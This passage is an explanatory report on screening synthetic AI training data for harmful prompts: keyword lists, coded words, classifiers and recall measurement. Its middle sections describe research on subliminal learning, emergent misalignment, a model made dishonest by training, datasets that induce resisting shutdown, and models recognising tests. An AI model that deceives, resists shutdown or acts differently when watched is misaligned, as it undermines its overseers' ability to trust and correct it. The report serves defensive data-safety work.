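| Synonym or paraphrase | "delete" | "omit" | Few false alarms if the synonym is rare |
| Euphemism | "gun" | "heater" | Flags household appliances |
| Ordinary word with a coded sense | "effeminate" | "soy", as an insult | Flags recipes |
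| Description without naming | "robin" | "small red bird" | No single word to add |
| Spelling variant | "haemorrhagic" | "hemorrhagic" | Almost no false alarms |
| Another language | "poison" | "Gift" (German) | Flags English prompts about presents |
| Harm across several turns | A medicine's name | "How much of it is too much?" | No word to add |

A euphemism replaces a blunt or forbidden word, and readers can often tell from the sentence that something else is meant. *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) gives "heater" as an example. A coded word is harder to notice because the sentence also makes sense with the word's ordinary meaning. In practice the two overlap, and both cause the same problem for a keyword list when the word is common.

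Keyword lists have the most trouble with text that describes something without naming it. In a study by Furnas and colleagues, students described common objects and could write anything except the object's name. Other people guessed the right object from what they wrote about 80% of the time, but a search for the name would have found none of the descriptions.

In synthetic dialogues, harm can be spread across several turns. One message may name a medicine for an innocent reason, and a later one may ask how much of it is too much. Software that screens each message separately misses the later one because it contains no listed word, and a reviewer who sees only the earlier one has no reason to remove it. Screening the whole dialogue as one text solves part of this but produces more false alarms, and it can still miss harm that comes from combining several ordinary answers, since none of them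 may contain a listed word.

### Ordinary words with a second meaning

A dogwhistle is an expression that has an ordinary meaning for most people and another, often hateful, meaning for a particular group. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) contains a glossary of 340 dogwhistles, with more than 1,000 variant forms. One entry is "cosmopolitan", which most people understand as "worldly" and some antisemites use to mean "Jewish".

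Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, used that glossary as a keyword list to search Reddit comments and speeches in the US Congress, and found about 7.1 million matches. They gave GPT-4 a sample of 100,000 matches, along with each term's coded meaning, and kept only the 16,550 (about one in six) that it labelled as coded in three separate runs. They checked 400 of these by hand and found that 85.3% had been labelled correctly.

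The true share of coded uses in the sample could be higher than one in six, because the three-run rule gave up some recall to gain precision. But the comments came from 45 controversial forums, where coded uses are presumably much more common than in ordinary text. In a general set of synthetic prompts, nearly every match for "soy" would be about food.

Suppose such a word appears in 2% of the harmless prompts in the invented set and in 5 of the 50 harmful prompts that the list misses, and none of these prompts already matches another term. Adding the word raises recall from 90% to 91%, but it also adds 1,995 prompts to the review queue, which take nearly 17 hours to read at 30 seconds each. A reviewer who recognises 80% of harmful prompts would find four of the five. A rare technical name that appears in ten harmless prompts and two harmful ones would add only six minutes of reading.

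Even when a keyword list flags a coded term, the reviewer has to know the code. Kruk and colleagues had 62 crowd workers judge 100 sentences, half of which contained a dogwhistle. The workers correctly judged whether one was present 66.8% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and picked out the right term only 49% of the time. A reviewer who doesn't know the second meaning of "soy" will clear a prompt that was flagged for it.

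GPT-4 correctly judged whether a dogwhistle was present in 85% of the same sentences, or 86.6% after seeing a few examples. Current models would probably do better than those from 2024 on terms that people have already documented, but their performance on new terms is less certain. *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) points out that both Mendelsohn and colleagues and Kruk and colleagues ran only small tests of whether models could detect novel dogwhistles. The same uncertainty applies to algospeak, which *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes as language that people adapt to avoid automated moderation while remaining understandable to a broad audience.

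A builder must therefore choose between missing the coded uses of an ordinary word and filling the review queue with its harmless uses. One compromise is to put such words on a separate list and let a model clear their matches, while people still review every match for an unambiguous term. This turns the screen back into a cascade for those words, with a cascade's risks, but the usual alternative is to leave the words out.

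The task is easier for a model when the prompt includes the word to examine and its coded meaning. On 124 labelled sentences, Kruk and colleagues raised GPT-4's precision to 96.2% by keeping only answers that stayed the same over repeated runs. Precision fell to 85.3% in the later hand check, which suggests that the labelled sentences were easier than real ones. The developer also needs a rule for refusals. In this test, Google's interface for Gemini blocked some answers, and another model, Mixtral, sometimes declined to answer. Software that treats a missing answer as "safe" would pass the sentences that most strongly triggered the safeguards.

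### When a model writes the prompts

People on a drugs forum write "ice" because other members understand it. A model generating training prompts has no moderator to evade, so slang and coded words are probably rarer in its output unless the developer asks for them. Polite and indirect wording is probably a bigger problem, because chat models often write in a formal, careful style. One might write "a substance that could cause harm" where a person would write "poison". These claims about models are inferences, because the studies above tested language written by people.

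A developer's own instructions can make the problem worse. If the developer tells the generator to avoid the words on the keyword list, screening the output with that list will find almost no matches, even if harmful requests remain. The model can still describe things without naming them, as the students in the object experiment did easily. The developer may then take an empty review queue as evidence that the dataset is clean. It is safer to tell the generator which subjects to avoid without giving it the list.

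The developer's choice of style also affects what a keyword list catches. A generator told to write like a curious teenager would use few of the terms that EleutherAI took from research papers.

Keyword lists may work better on synthetic text from one model than on text from many people. When people in the editing experiment described the same kind of correction twice, they used the same main verb 34% of the time, compared with 8% for two different people. If a model's wording is also more consistent than that of different people, a builder could learn many of its habitual phrases from a modest sample of its output. The benefit would last only until the developer changed the model or its instructions.

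### Asking a model for more terms

The easiest fix is to have a language model suggest synonyms and related terms. Mendelsohn and colleagues used many differently worded requests to ask GPT-3 for examples of dogwhistles. Altogether, it produced 153 of the 340 in their glossary (45%), including 69.4% of the terms typical of political speech and other formal settings but only 12.9% of the informal ones from the internet. Newer models were trained on more of the internet, but they are probably still best at producing the terms that people have written about most, which are also the easiest for a human compiler to find.

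On average, 66.8% of GPT-3's frequent suggestions were real dogwhistles. The share ranged from 50% for transphobic terms to 91.3% when the request didn't specify a group. The errors included phrases that named a group openly, so a person had to check the suggestions. A real dogwhistle can still be a bad list entry if people rarely use it in its coded sense, and the 66.8% figure doesn't measure how often they do.

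The wording of the request also matters. When the researchers asked GPT-3 what a term meant, it gave the covert meaning in 8.5% of its answers. The share rose to 54.3% when the request defined "dogwhistle" and said that the term "secretly" meant something. A builder who asks once, in plain words, may wrongly conclude that a model can't identify a term's covert meaning.

### Finding terms from their surroundings

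Another approach is to look for words that appear in similar contexts to those already on the list. Word2vec, an older method, gives each word a list of numbers called an embedding, so that words with similar contexts get similar numbers. The builder takes the words closest to the known terms. But word2vec gives each word only one embedding. If most people who write "ice" mean frozen water, the drug sense has little effect on the word's embedding.

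Zhu and colleagues developed a method that looks at individual sentences instead. For drugs, it works as follows:

1. The program finds sentences that contain a known drug name and blanks out the name.
2. BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, predicts the missing word. If no known drug name is among its top five predictions, the program discards the sentence as uninformative. "Why is it so hard to find ___?" is one such sentence.
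3. For every word in BERT's vocabulary, the program adds up the probabilities that BERT gives it across the remaining sentences. The words with the highest totals are the candidate euphemisms.

They tested both methods on 1.27 million Reddit posts from forums about drugs and online black markets, 311,000 posts for weapons, and 2.9 million posts from the social network Gab for sexual terms. The table gives the share of each method's suggestions that appeared in official or slang lists of euphemisms.

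| Suggestions | Drugs | Weapons | Sexual terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec, top 10 | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Word2vec, top 100 | 9% | 18% | 9% |
| Fill in the blank, top 10 | 50% | 40% | 70% |
| Fill in the blank, top 100 | 36% | 20% | 19% |

These figures somewhat understate the performance of both methods, because the reference lists were incomplete. The researchers looked at ten of the new method's supposed errors for drugs and judged only five to be plainly wrong. The others included "mushrooms", a real drug term missing from the official list.

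Adding all the top 100 suggestions to a keyword list would still be a mistake. With word2vec, about 90 of the 100 drug suggestions would be wrong or unconfirmed, and many would be common words. But a person can read 100 candidates in a few minutes and reject the bad ones before they produce thousands of matches.

Zhu and colleagues could not measure recall, the share of euphemisms in the posts that each method found, because some listed euphemisms never appeared in the posts and others may have appeared only in their ordinary sense ("chicken" can mean methamphetamine or the bird). In early experiments on racial slurs, the new method produced many false matches. It also needs many sentences about the hazard, and a set with only 500 harmful prompts may not contain enough.

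Reviewers also need to know what a suspicious word stands for. Zhu and colleagues trained a second program to guess the meaning from the surrounding sentences. For drug euphemisms, its first guess among 33 drugs was right 20% of the time, compared with 3% by chance, and its top three guesses included the right drug 38% of the time. These guesses are useful as hints but too unreliable to decide what happens to a prompt.

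### Learning from the misses

A builder can also take new terms from harmful prompts that the list is known to have missed, but many of those terms will never come up again. In the descriptions of common objects, more than 340 words appeared only once, and new words kept turning up as the researchers collected more data. Adding rare words does little harm, since words that people used less often tended to be slightly more specific, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.30. The best candidates to add are specific terms that appear in several misses.

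The terms a builder can add to the list depend on how the builder found its misses. If the list and the classifier miss 40 of the same prompts in the invented set, the classifier catches only 10 of the 50 that the list misses. Terms from those 10 mainly help the list catch prompts like those the classifier already flags. To learn the vocabulary of the other 40, someone has to read prompts that neither screen flagged.

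### Training a classifier on paraphrases

When adding any word would flood the queue, the remaining option is a classifier that relies less on particular words. Ordinary classifiers can still be sensitive to them. Mendelsohn and colleagues filled 237 hateful sentence templates with either a standard name for a group or a dogwhistle, and Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, scored the dogwhistle versions as less toxic on average. Zhu and colleagues found a smaller effect when they replaced sexual terms with euphemisms, which lowered the average score from 0.612 to 0.522. Euphemisms for weapons barely changed the score.

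To make a classifier less dependent on particular words, a developer can have a model rewrite known harmful prompts and train the classifier on both versions. The developer should rewrite harmless prompts too, because otherwise the classifier may learn to recognise the rewriting style instead of the harm. All versions of a prompt should go either into the training data or into the test data. If they are split between the two, the test partly measures whether the classifier remembers prompts it has seen.

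For their program that guesses meanings, Zhu and colleagues trained a classifier on sentences with the drug names blanked out, so it had to use the rest of the sentence. It distinguished these from random sentences with 90.1% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of both. If it made errors equally often on each kind, its false positive rate would be 9.9%, and at a prevalence of 0.5% its precision would be 4.4%, slightly below the hypothetical keyword screen's 5.4%. Distinguishing a harmful question about a drug from a pharmacist's question would be harder, because the words around the blank can be almost the same.

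## What can training data carry with no telltale words at all?

A reader who understands a harmful prompt can remove it even if it contains none of the listed keywords. In some datasets, however, every item is harmless to read, so a reader finds nothing to remove, yet a model trained on the whole set behaves worse afterwards. The most extreme examples are lists of numbers.

### Traits hidden in numbers

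Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect, which they named subliminal learning, in a 2025 preprint and in the journal *Nature* in April 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the main experiment on openly available models:

1. They gave one copy of a model, the teacher, a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) telling it that it loved a certain animal.
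2. The teacher continued sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A program discarded every answer that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never saw the instruction about the animal.
5. They asked the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

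The original model mentioned a wolf in 8.9% of its answers. The student mentioned one in up to 50.4% when the researchers trained and tested it with the model's default system prompt, and in up to 97.9% with one that called the model ChatGPT. A love of dolphins did not carry over to the student in their main tests.

The filter in step 3 is stricter than any word list a developer could use on real prompts, since it leaves only digits and punctuation. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in code and written-out reasoning. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese press notice on the journal version, they also tested a misaligned teacher. They removed numbers with negative associations (probably including 666), but the student still became misaligned and gave harmful answers. Most of the traits they tested were much simpler, such as favourite animals and trees, and Nature Asia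 reports that they want more research on complex ones.

### Why a shared base model matters

The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and the student start from the same base model. Developers of synthetic data often meet this condition. *Self-Instruct*, for example, fine-tuned GPT-3 on data that GPT-3 had written.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. The system prompt shifts the teacher's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, in a fairly constant direction:

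v = average activation with the trait prompt − average activation with a neutral prompt

Adding v to a model's activations makes it favour the animal and also slightly changes the numbers it writes. The student is trained to predict those numbers, and shifting its own activations along v helps it do so, which also makes it favour the animal. When the researchers removed v from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. The student did acquire the trait when they added v to the teacher's activations without any system prompt.

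The effect of v on the numbers depends on the particular model. Blank and colleagues measured this by how much adding v reduced a model's prediction error on a set of numbers:

relative reduction = (error without v − error with v) / error without v

Steering with v reduced a model's error on numbers that the same model had written. Steering a different model, OLMo, with its own version of v increased its error on numbers from Qwen. A student with a different base model is therefore unlikely to learn the shift.

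The teacher and student don't have to be identical copies. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) paired teachers and students saved at different points in pretraining. Transfer was weak when both came from early in pretraining, and generally stronger when either came from later.

The training method matters as well. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's original weights W₀ and learns a small correction:

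W = W₀ + (α / r) × BA

The rank r limits how complex the correction BA can be, and α sets its size. Transfer peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found transfer only with low-rank training. These results are reassuring for developers who train all the weights, but they may not be conclusive. Cloud and colleagues reliably found transfer in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models.

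A trait can pass to a student that trains on none of the teacher's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student wrote the texts itself and a judge model scored them, so the trait could pass only through the ranking. Traits passed this way for some pairs of traits and some students but not for others.

### Harmless subjects with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it misaligned on subjects unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad but uneven across test questions. A programmer could at least recognise the insecure code, as a doctor could recognise the wrong health advice in the experiment with GPT-4o's answers.

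Later experiments used less suspicious data. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned a model on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. The model gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after training on the mildest mathematical errors and to over 60% after training on the worst, with little loss of general ability.

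They then trained models on one false fact at a time, using 12 recent events whose true outcomes the model had already learned. For each event they wrote one dataset in which the model's answers give the false outcome and another that describes a world where it happened. The first kind produced more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and GPT-4o, asked to judge harm, flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged 76% to 99% of datasets of openly bad medical and financial advice, so they could detect harm that was visible in the text.

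Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the misalignment comes from training a model to assert things it still represents internally as false. The more strongly the model still represented the true fact, the more misaligned its answers were, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on two sets of questions. This is fairly strong evidence for a link, but it covers only 12 facts, and one of them, about Pluto, didn't fit the pattern.

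A fact-checker could catch all of these errors. But a model may also disbelieve a true statement, such as news from after its training, and the researchers suspect that training on such statements carries the same risk. They didn't test this directly, because the model already believed all the true facts in their experiment.

In another experiment, researchers trained a model on harmless personal details that matched Adolf Hitler's, such as his favourite soup or composer, and the model began to identify as him. According to the notes to Qureshi's 2026 interview with Owain Evans, whose team works on emergent misalignment, this data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit. That seems plausible if reviewers judge one item at a time, because only the combination of details points to Hitler.

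### How well experts predict the effects

Something similar has happened in a commercial model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the previous model, Opus 4.7, had training focused on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty".

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the business-skills material as an ordinary-looking dataset. Anthropic's account refers only to "training", so the material may have been practice tasks rather than texts a reviewer could read. The account includes no examples, so outsiders can't judge whether a careful reader would have noticed anything.

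Ye and colleagues, from the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, also tested how well experts predict such effects. They recruited 25 machine-learning researchers and used 64 datasets, each known to induce at least one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or recommending drunk driving. Participants saw ten examples from a dataset, could open all 150, and chose the behaviour they expected it to induce. Four participants failed an attention check, leaving 21 participants and 168 predictions.

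Many datasets turned out to induce several behaviours, so the researchers decided after the study to accept any of them as correct. The table also gives the stricter score, which counts only the behaviour each dataset was designed to induce. The last row is calculated from the published figures.

| | Any induced behaviour | Intended behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
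| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |
| Always answering "resisting shutdown" | about 67% | 12.5% |

The participants did better than chance, but on the looser score they did slightly worse than they would have by giving the same answer every time. Most of them weren't careless. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset and opened extra examples in 35% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol also benefited from the looser score, because when it missed the intended behaviour it usually answered "resisting shutdown". Its 57% on the stricter score is better evidence that it could find clues the participants missed.

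Reading would probably work better on ordinary data than these results suggest, because Ye and colleagues had searched for datasets with effects that are hard to foresee. But the test was easier than real review in one respect, because participants knew that each dataset had a side effect and chose from eight possibilities, whereas a reviewer of synthetic prompts doesn't know whether there is any effect.

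### Why better screening of the text is not enough

A longer keyword list would not have helped in the number experiments, because the data had no words to list. Adding "soup" or "composer" to a list would flag thousands of harmless prompts without identifying the combination that matters.

More attentive reviewers would make fewer ordinary errors, but they would still judge items one by one. Suppose a teacher model with an unwanted trait wrote all 100,000 prompts in the invented set, and reviewers found and removed all 500 harmful ones. The screen's recall would be 100%, but the other 99,500 prompts could still pass on the trait. Recall and precision would not measure this because they count harmful items, and none of the remaining prompts is harmful on its own.

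GPT-5.6 Sol's score suggests that a developer should have a model read whole datasets and predict their effects, which takes little effort. But in a similar multiple-choice test by Ye and colleagues, all three models missed the intended behaviour in 20% of the full collection. Number sequences may contain nothing that any reader could recognise.

### Measuring how data affects a model's activations

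One alternative is to run the training data through the model before training and measure its activations. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that filtered text about weapons, proposed doing this with persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as dishonesty. If h is the activation that a training example produces and v is the persona vector, the example's score is

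score = (h · v) / |v|

A dataset with an unusually high average score is suspicious, and the developer can leave it out or investigate it before paying for any training.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested eight persona vectors on their false-fact datasets. Both false versions scored higher than matched true versions for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, although text filters had found almost nothing. The two false versions had similar scores even though one misaligned the model more, so the scores differed between false and true data but didn't indicate how much the false data would misalign the model.

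The test also relied on comparing each dataset with a true twin. Developers don't usually have one for synthetic prompts, so they would have to compare new data with an older set that had caused no trouble.

*DataShield* (2026) applies a related idea to ordinary instructions. It starts from the hypothesis that harmless fine-tuning data weakens a model's safety mainly by making the model more compliant. The method uses one direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts and another that separates compliance from refusal.

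Developers might be able to screen number sequences with the error measure of Blank and colleagues. If adding a "dishonesty" vector to a model makes it better at predicting a set of numbers, a dishonest copy of that model may have written them. The researchers used the measure to explain transfer and did not test it as a screen. Like persona vectors, it can detect only the traits that a developer thinks to check.

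### Recording which model wrote the data

Subliminal learning depends on a shared base model, so a developer with good enough records can judge the risk without reading the data. This is an inference, since the experiments did not test record-keeping. The records should identify the generating model, its exact saved version and any model that scored or ranked the data. They should also include the system prompt, because an instruction there was enough to create the trait in these experiments.

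If a generator turns out to have an unwanted trait, the developer can find everything it wrote and check which student models share its base. Regenerating the data with an unrelated model should remove most of the risk of subliminal transfer. NVIDIA's team deleted synthetic examples containing phrases such as "our nation/party". If the models that wrote the data had shared a base with the student, deleting those examples might not have removed the political slant.

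Changing the generator would help much less with the datasets that Ye and colleagues collected. They first found the effects in a small model. When they trained five other models on the same data, 72% of the datasets had the effect in all five. These effects mostly come from what the data contains, so a different generator that wrote similar examples could cause them again.

### Testing the trained model

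The most direct check is to train the model and see how it behaves. A developer can start with a small model, which takes less compute. Ye and colleagues found that 82% of the side effects they saw in a model with 1.7 billion parameters also appeared in one about eight times larger. Their figures don't show how often a larger model has side effects that a small one lacks, so finding no side effects in the small model is weaker evidence about the larger one than finding some.

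Anthropic tests its finished models on a large scale. In its automated audit of Opus 4.8, two investigator models each worked from about 1,300 starting instructions, and most of the roughly 2,600 investigations included many conversations. An audit like this can find bad behaviour regardless of what kind of data caused it.

Tests can miss an effect when their prompts differ from those used in training. The wolf student trained with the default system prompt mentioned a wolf in 50.4% of its answers when tested with that prompt, but in 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite similar results for emergent misalignment, where after harmless data was mixed in, general tests missed the problem but prompts resembling the training data still revealed it. Tests should therefore include prompts in the style of the training set.

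Tests of the student should also cover traits related to the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often became more likely to express both the teacher's traits and related ones. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify acquired traits from the changes that LoRA makes to the student's weights, without the training data or a list of test questions.

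A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 could tell real use from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy. The model's behaviour changed only modestly when Anthropic suppressed its internal signs of this awareness, so the audit results are probably still informative.

Even a reliable test shows only that something is wrong, so the developer still has to find the data responsible. Fixing the problem can also weaken useful abilities. Anthropic removed the business-skills training for Opus 4.8, and the new model didn't repeat its predecessor's misconduct in a simulated retail business. But it made less money, because it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals.

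## How can recall be measured when the missed items are unseen?

Two lawyers defending a large corporate lawsuit searched a database of just under 40,000 documents and believed they were finding more than 75% of the relevant ones. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, measured the true figure at about 20%. The lawyers could see that most of what they retrieved was useful (precision averaged 79%), but they could not see what they had missed. A developer who reads only the matches from a keyword screen can likewise judge its precision but not its recall.

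The lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Paralegals who knew the case turned each one into a query for STAIRS, IBM's text-search program, and kept revising it until the lawyer stated in writing that the results were good enough. Blair and Maron then looked for what the searches had missed. For most requests, under 2% of the database was relevant, so a random sample of manageable size would have contained very few relevant documents. They therefore sampled the parts of the database where misses were most likely. If a query required four terms together, for example, they looked at documents containing some of the four but not all. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing they weren't ordinary search results.

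Blair and Maron calculated recall for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. These figures are upper limits, because they did not sample the rest of the database. Many of the missed documents used unexpected words, such as "event" or "unfortunate situation" for an accident. Tracing one technical device through its various names took more than 40 hours, and the search ended only because time ran out.

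STAIRS's 20% recall is a poor forecast for a keyword screen, because STAIRS queries often required four or five terms at once to keep the results short, while a screen usually flags any text with a single match. Salton (1986) called the program itself typical of the text-search systems then in use. In *STAIRS Redux*, Blair (1996) says that IBM claimed recall of 80–90% from its own internal studies, and he warns that an evaluator who makes little effort to find misses will report high recall.

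### What later legal evaluations changed

The STAIRS test took six months and cost almost half a million dollars. Since 1992, research groups have shared such costs through the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), run by a US government institute. The groups search the same documents for the same requests, and independent assessors judge the results, which allows a fair comparison of methods.

It also showed how much the scores depend on the assessors. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, consider 65% recall with 65% precision a good result under these conditions. An expert who read the whole collection would score about the same if a second expert judged the answers. A developer who measures 98% recall should therefore check who labelled the test items and whether the labellers knew what the screen had flagged.

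Grossman and Cormack also object that law firms often test only the software in the middle of a search. If a keyword search finds 70% of the relevant documents, the software keeps 80% of those and reviewers keep 75% of what the software kept, the whole process finds 42%. To measure the recall of the whole process for synthetic data, too, a developer should sample the prompts about to enter training, including matches that reviewers have cleared. The examples below give recall for the two screens only.

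### Reading a sample of what no screen flagged

The most direct method is elusion sampling, in which people read a random sample of the unflagged prompts. The share they find harmful estimates the elusion rate, the share of harmful items among everything that no screen flagged. Then:

estimated recall = harmful flagged / (harmful flagged + elusion rate × number unflagged)

In the invented set, the keyword screen and the classifier together flag 492.5 harmful prompts if their errors are independent, and leave 90,632 prompts unflagged. Suppose people read 3,000 of the unflagged prompts and find nothing harmful. The formula gives a recall of 100%, but a sample can easily contain no harmful prompts even when the group it came from does.

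The rule of three gives an upper limit on the number of missed prompts. If the true elusion rate is p, the chance that n random prompts include no harmful one is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a sample of n with no harmful prompts supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the elusion rate is below 3/n. For 3,000 prompts the limit is 0.1%, or about 91 missed prompts among the 90,632. The sample therefore supports only the claim that recall is at least about 84%.

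| Unflagged prompts read, none harmful | Reading time | Could have missed up to | Recall is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.5 hours | 906 | 35% |
| 3,000 | 25 hours | 91 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 83 hours | 27 | 95% |
| 27,000 | 225 hours | 10 | 98% |

Supporting a recall of 98% requires a sample of 27,000 unflagged prompts, which would take nearly three times as long to read as all the flagged prompts. The rule assumes that the sample is a small part of the whole, and correcting for that reduces 27,000 to about 23,400. Even a sample of 27,000 would probably fail to support 98%. The screens' true recall is 98.5%, but that leaves seven or eight harmful prompts among the unflagged ones, and the sample would include at least one of them about 93% of the time. A single find would lower the supported recall to about 97%.

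Small samples tend to overestimate recall. If the two screens share 40 misses, true recall is 92%, but a sample of 3,000 would contain none of those 40 about a quarter of the time. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives the example of a legal search with a true recall of 25%. An evaluator who reads 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents will estimate 31% on average. About one time in 20, the unretrieved sample will contain nothing relevant, and the estimate will be 100%. Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own searches an incentive to read fewer documents.

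He recommends reporting recall as a range instead of a single figure. His preferred method uses the samples to generate many plausible pairs of totals for the relevant documents found and the relevant documents missed. It calculates recall for each pair and reports the middle 95% of the results. Legal evaluations had previously used intervals that were often too narrow.

Sampling from the whole set, flagged and unflagged together, is usually worse. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), estimating recall to within 5 points requires a sample containing about 385 relevant documents. At a prevalence of 0.5%, that means reading 77,000 of the 100,000 prompts. Grossman and Cormack complain that legal vendors imply a sample of 385 documents in total gives the same precision. Here, a sample of that size would contain about two harmful prompts.

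Reviewers who know that a sample comes from unflagged prompts will expect it to be clean, so the developer should hide its source from them, as Blair and Maron did. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the harmful prompts they read, finding none in a sample of 3,000 supports a recall of 81% instead of 84%.

### Reading more where misses are likely

A developer can read fewer prompts by sampling more heavily from those whose classifier scores fell just short of the threshold. Suppose the screens share 40 misses, which leaves 90,665 prompts unflagged. Of these, 5,000 have moderately high scores, and these include 30 of the misses. The developer reads 3,000 prompts, divided as follows.

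| Classifier score | Unflagged prompts | Harmful | Number read | Harmful prompts found, on average | Each find counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately high | 5,000 | 30 | 1,000 | 6 | 5 |
| Low | 85,665 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.23 | 42.8 |

The last column corrects for the uneven sampling. People read one in five of the moderately high group, so each harmful prompt they find there stands for five. In the low group, each stands for about 43. The average estimate is 6 × 5 + 0.23 × 42.8, or 40, which matches the true number. Its typical error is about 23 prompts, compared with 34 for a plain random sample of 3,000. A plain sample would need about 6,300 prompts to do as well.

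The saving applies mainly to near misses. Reviewers would usually find no harmful prompts in their sample of the low group, but by the rule of three the group could still contain up to 128. A developer can't neglect this group, because keyword matching is supposed to catch harmful prompts that the classifier confidently calls safe.

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, tested a way to estimate recall in a simulation where the true recall was 0.95. It sampled 60 items from each of ten groups and reweighted the results. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates averaged almost exactly 0.95, and their spread was less than half that of estimates from plain random sampling.

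Pinterest uses a continuous version of this idea. For prompts, where there are no page views to take into account, the chance of sampling an item would be proportional to

sᵞ + ε

where s is the risk score, γ controls how strongly the sampling favours high scores, and ε is a small number that gives every item some chance of selection. Each harmful item then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues report that using risk scores produced 6 to 11 times as many violations among the same number of labelled items.

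Their simulations also show that γ can be set too high. Raising it from 0 to 1 narrowed the uncertainty interval by about 46%, but at γ = 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1. When sampling favours high scores that strongly, the occasional violation with a low score gets a very large weight and can dominate the estimate. Making the risk scores much worse at separating violations from harmless items did less damage, widening the interval by 63% but leaving the estimate correct on average.

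A language model can do much of the reading, but people need to check the prompts it flags. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when one item in 1,000 is a violation, a labeller that wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000 will nearly double the estimated violation rate. Harmful prompts are even rarer among those that no screen flagged. Checking takes little time because the model should flag only a handful of prompts.

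### A recall of 99.1% that may be 92%

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews research on using language models to test software. Claude Opus 4.8 screened 2,245 titles and abstracts for the review, keeping 178 and excluding 2,067. Two people then read all 178 and a random 10% sample of the exclusions, without seeing the model's decisions. They agreed that 114 of the 178 and one of the 207 sampled exclusions belonged in the next stage. The model had therefore kept 114 of the 115 relevant records in this verification set, a recall of 99.1%.

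That figure counts the miss once, but the miss was found in a one-in-ten sample, so it stands for about 10. The 114 correct decisions came from a complete reading and need no scaling. Recall is therefore 114 out of 124, or 92%.

The uncertainty is large because the estimate depends on a single miss. Mughal and Bilal calculate a 95% interval of 0.01% to 2.66% for the share of exclusions that were wrong. Applying this interval to the 1,860 exclusions nobody re-read gives between 0 and about 50 further misses, and a recall between 69% and 99%. They project about nine further misses and treat them as a limitation of their review. If there were 10 misses in all, a 10% sample would have contained none of them about a third of the time, and recall on the verification set would then have been 100%.

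People could have settled the question by reading the remaining 1,860 records, which would take about 16 hours at 30 seconds each. At the same rate, reading all 90,632 unflagged prompts in the invented set would take about 755 hours.

### Estimating the total from two screens

Capture-recapture seems to avoid most of this reading. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. With two screens in place of two catches:

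estimated total = found by the list × found by the classifier / found by both

Suppose again that both screens miss the same 40 harmful prompts in the invented set. People read everything flagged and confirm that the list found 450 harmful prompts and the classifier 425, with 415 found by both. The estimated total is 450 × 425 / 415, or about 461. The two screens together found 460 different harmful prompts, so their combined recall appears to be 99.8%. The set actually contains 500 harmful prompts, so the true recall is 92%.

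The error comes from assuming independence. The classifier finds 415 of the list's 450, or 92%, and the calculation assumes that it does equally well on the prompts the list missed. In fact it finds only 10 of those 50. Using the covariance c from the formulas for combining screens, with Rk and Rc again standing for the recalls of the list and the classifier:

estimated total = true total × (Rk × Rc) / (Rk × Rc + c)

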